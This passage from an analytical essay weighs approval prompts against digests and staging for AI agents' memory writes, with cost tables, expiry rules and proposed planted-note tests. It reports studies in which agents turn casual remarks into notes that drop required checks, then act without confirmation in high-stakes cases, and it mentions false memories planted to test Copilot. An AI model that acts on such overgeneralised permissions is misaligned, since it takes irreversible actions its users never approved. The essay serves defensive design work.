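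A more serious objection to the staged figures is that they leave out the early harm even from bad notes that the user later approves. That is correct if the danger passes before the digest, as when a note about a temporary payment procedure could only have misled the agent that afternoon. But a false preference can do the same damage a day later. If staging only postpones the harm from missed notes, the total for the third case is 10,065 seconds with an L of 5 seconds, only 42 less than with prompts. In the first case, the staged digest's total would be 364 seconds, which is higher than the live digest's. Staging gives the user more time to catch a bad note, but it doesn't help much if she approves the list without reading it.

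### Prompts for a few notes, staging for the rest

A builder doesn't have to treat every note the same way. If the user is going to open a digest anyway, adding one more note to it costs no extra overhead. The choice for that note then depends on three costs, again with equal catch rates, d, and without H:

| Treatment | Cost per note |
|---|---|
| Approval prompt | s + f·(1 − d)·E |
| Live, reviewed in the digest | f·E |
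| Staged, reviewed in the digest | (1 − f)·L |

With a 10-second overhead, 2% bad notes and a 14% catch rate, a prompt beats a live write only if E is above about an hour. It also beats staging only if the note is urgent. If E is eight hours, a prompt is worthwhile only when waiting for the digest would waste more than about 8.6 minutes.

Prompts therefore suit writes that need to take effect at once and could lead to an irreversible action. Suppose that, during the Friday emergency, several agents share a searchable memory, and one of them tries to store "send all payments through the backup provider". The other agents need this note immediately, but if it is wrong, they could charge customers through the wrong account. The agent should therefore prompt the developer to approve or reject the note before storing it.

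The note about tests could also lead to an irreversible mistake, but it can wait for the digest. She has already told her agent to skip the tests for this deployment, so no agent needs the note that afternoon.

Suppose 1 of the 20 notes is like the payment note, with an E of 28,800 seconds and an L of 600. The other 19 each have an E of 600 seconds and an L of 5.

| Design | Cost per session |
|---|---|
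| Prompts for all 20 | 891 s |
| Live digest | 864 s |
| Staged digest | 741 s |
| Prompt for 1, staged digest for 19 | **658 s** |

Most of the mixture's remaining loss is the 495 seconds of expected harm from the one prompt, because the user still misses 86% of bad notes there. If she reads a rare prompt more carefully and catches 60% of them, the total loss falls to 394 seconds. That improvement is plausible but unproven, since Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session. If staging only postpones the harm from missed notes, the mixture's total loss is 855 seconds, just 10 seconds less than the live digest's.

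AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, recommends a similar division for agents' actions. An agent can take low-risk, reversible actions on its own, has to keep a human operator informed of medium-risk ones, and needs approval for high-risk or irreversible ones. A gateway outside the agent enforces these rules, so nothing the agent says can override them. Nous Research's Hermes already combines prompts and staging, but it chooses between them based on where the conversation takes place rather than on what effects the note could have.

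The notes are hard to sort because a dangerous one can come from a trivial exchange. In *The Memory Trap* (2026), agents carried out 20 low-stakes coding operations, such as deleting an outdated to-do file. When an agent asked for confirmation, the user replied with something like "you don't need to keep asking me", and the agent could save a note about it. The researchers then gave agents such notes in simulated high-stakes situations and measured how often they acted without a necessary check. They concluded that agents overgeneralise from harmless interactions. A program that sorts notes by the risk of the original task would misclassify these notes. The program should instead look for notes that remove a check or grant a permission, whatever the task was.

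Other designs use automatic rules to decide which notes to hold back. *Understanding Stage-Wise Utility-Risk Trade-offs in LLM Agent Memory* (2026) compares several such rules. One quarantines every note from an untrusted source, and another quarantines notes inconsistent with verified results, such as something the user has confirmed. *MemTX* (2026) holds a note for the user when it conflicts with a note from a different, equally authoritative source. If one source has more authority, the program decides by itself.

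These rules could easily let the Friday note through because it came from the user, a trusted source. MemTX gives user input enough authority to pass its evidence check even when the agent has little confidence in the note. The program should stage any note whose classification is uncertain, so that a sorting mistake delays a good note instead of putting a bad one straight into memory.

The number of prompts also needs a limit, or an overcautious sorter will bring back the original problem. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) tests agents that have a fixed limit on interrupting the user and review their own questions before asking. Adding memory reduced the demand on user attention by 6.2% compared with self-review alone. Review and memory upkeep together added about 8 seconds of computing delay per session. For memory writes, a builder could start with one prompt per session and stage anything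 beyond that, including urgent notes.

Users may also start to assume that a note without a prompt is safe. A check on the agent's actions gives some protection when the sorting fails. If the agent always has to ask before it releases code without running the tests, the Friday note can do much less damage, whatever the developer did with it. Anthropic's automated check runs when the agent is about to act, though the company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. A check like this lowers E, which makes it easier to do without prompts, but it won't catch a one-sided answer or a badly written email.

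### Letting unreviewed notes expire

Even with few prompts, some live notes will stay unreviewed, and the trial period suggested earlier removes good ones along with the bad.

Expiring an unreviewed live note is worthwhile when

f × the harm a bad note would still do > (1 − f) × the cost of replacing a good note

Suppose the user needs 30 seconds to restate and approve a lost preference. If 2% of notes are bad, letting notes expire saves time overall when a bad one would otherwise waste more than 1,470 seconds, or about 25 minutes. A wrong rule about deployments could easily waste more than that. The program can keep guesses about things like someone's favourite band for longer, because a wrong one won't waste that much time.

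GitHub deletes memories that Copilot hasn't used for 28 days, and the period can start again whenever Copilot validates and uses one. This removes clutter but keeps the memories that influence the agent most often. To limit the harm from unreviewed memories, the period should start when the agent writes the memory, and only the user's approval should stop it.

Expiry can remove an agent's most important note because it is rarely used. An agent may need "never deploy during the December sale" once a year, and nobody will notice that it has gone until December. Munirathinam's memorywire doesn't require approval for expiry by default. A builder who uses expiry should put prohibitions and safety rules that are about to expire at the top of the next digest.

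### The nearest experiments

No published experiment seems to have compared approval prompts with a digest for agent memories. The calculations above therefore show which measurements matter, but not which design works best in practice.

The closest study is of *MemoSync* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a system in which developers and a coding agent manage memory together. Before each turn, the agent proposes new memories and changes to old ones, and the system stores only those the developer approves. The developer therefore reviews a small batch at the start of each turn, which is somewhere between a prompt and a digest.

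The researchers had 132 people who had used AI coding assistants build two rental websites over four sessions. A third used MemoSync, a third had an agent that managed its memory automatically, and a third shared an editable text file with the agent.

| | MemoSync | Automatic memory | Shared file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the coding tasks | 59.8% | 47.7% | 51.1% |
| Match between stored notes and what people wanted | 88.0% | 77.6% | 66.2% |
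| Times people looked at memory information | 70.3 | 7.3 | 8.7 |
| Times people approved or changed something | 25.3 | Under 1 | Under 1 |

Despite the extra activity, the researchers found no difference in perceived workload or in the time people spent on the tasks, which suggests that reviewing memories need not slow people down. But MemoSync also showed which memories the agent was using, let people stop the agent, and checked afterwards whether it had followed the memories, so the review may not have caused the better scores. People also rated the match themselves, and they may have rated notes more highly because they had approved them. The researchers planted no bad notes, so the study did not measure how often people would catch them under either design.

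In interviews before the system was built, all 12 developers wanted the agent to ask before writing to memory. Nine developers later used MemoSync on their own projects for a week, and some of them wanted fewer confirmations for simple instructions, explicit preferences and corrections. One thought the system should store a naming style preference without asking once the developer had stated it. This supports letting low-risk notes that repeat the user's own words take effect immediately, with a notice to the user. The Friday note wouldn't qualify, because "skip the tests" was an instruction for one deployment and the agent inferred the preference.

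Other studies compare designs for approving actions. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) examines how often people should confirm an agent's work during a multi-step task, compared with checking only at the end. Its results don't apply directly to memories, because an early mistake in such a task can spoil every later step, while a memory often has no effect until a later session.

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), 80 volunteers made 960 decisions about agents' requests on four different screens. Two of the screens showed the same facts and differed only in how they organised them. An experiment on memories could do the same by showing everyone the same notes and context and changing only when they appear. Otherwise, a digest with quotations might beat a bare prompt because of the quotations rather than its timing.

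### Testing the choice with planted notes

A builder can run this comparison with harmless planted notes. Airports use a version of this method called threat image projection, which inserts images of weapons into luggage scans.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed almost 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 officers at a European airport over four years. They compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through security. Officers who scored one standard deviation higher on the projected images had almost 50% higher odds of finding the real item.

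The scores were higher than those from the covert tests, perhaps because some projected images look artificial. They also rose over the years, and the researchers couldn't tell whether officers had become more skilled or had learned to recognise the images. For the same reasons, a catch rate measured with planted notes will probably be higher than the real one. It is more useful for comparing two designs, provided the planted notes look equally realistic in both.

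It took about 100 tests per officer to reach a reliability of 0.7, which means that 70% of the variation between officers' scores reflected real differences. When most officers scored above 90%, it took up to 189. If an agent makes 20 writes a session and the program plants notes at the airport's rate of 2.9%, a user would need about 170 sessions to see 100 planted notes, so they can't show whether a particular developer is careful.

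A test could work like this:

1. The builder randomly assigns users to prompts, a live digest or a staged digest, with the same information about each note.
2. The program takes a real one-off request from the user's conversation and turns it into a false habit. If she asked for one email in French, the planted note might be "User prefers emails in French".
3. The program shows the note in the assigned design, then reveals the test and discards the note as before. In the live digest, the note only looks live.

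A planted note based on a real request has a genuine source to quote, so it doesn't stand out in a digest. With about 240 planted notes per design, a test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference between catch rates of 14% and 24% at the 5% significance level.

The builder also has to record how many good notes people reject, because the tests might simply make them suspicious. Becker and colleagues found that planted targets helped people find more real ones with almost no extra false alarms. But in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, adding images that always contained a target raised the share of images with one from 4% to 44%. In the experiment with imitation tumours, both correct detections and false alarms increased. There was no convincing evidence that people were better at telling images with targets from those without than under the existing system, in which two people check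 each image.

Planted notes never reach the agent, so the builder can't use them to measure E or H. To measure those, the builder can give an agent bad notes in a separate test environment. GitHub did something similar when it put false memories in code repositories to see how Copilot's agents would handle them. To estimate f, the builder can ask users to slowly check a small random sample of real notes against the original conversations.

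The test results then go into the rule. Suppose the agent makes 12 writes a session, 3% of them bad, and the measured catch rates are 20% for prompts and 35% for a live digest. The overhead is 6 seconds per prompt and 45 seconds per digest, E is 600 seconds, and H is 3,600 seconds. Compared with prompts, the digest saves 72 seconds of interruptions and 194 seconds of later harm but adds 88 seconds, for a net saving of 178 seconds a session. With 240 planted notes per design, the 15-point difference in catch rates has a margin of error of about 8 points. If the difference were only 7 points, the digest would still save about 75 seconds a session.
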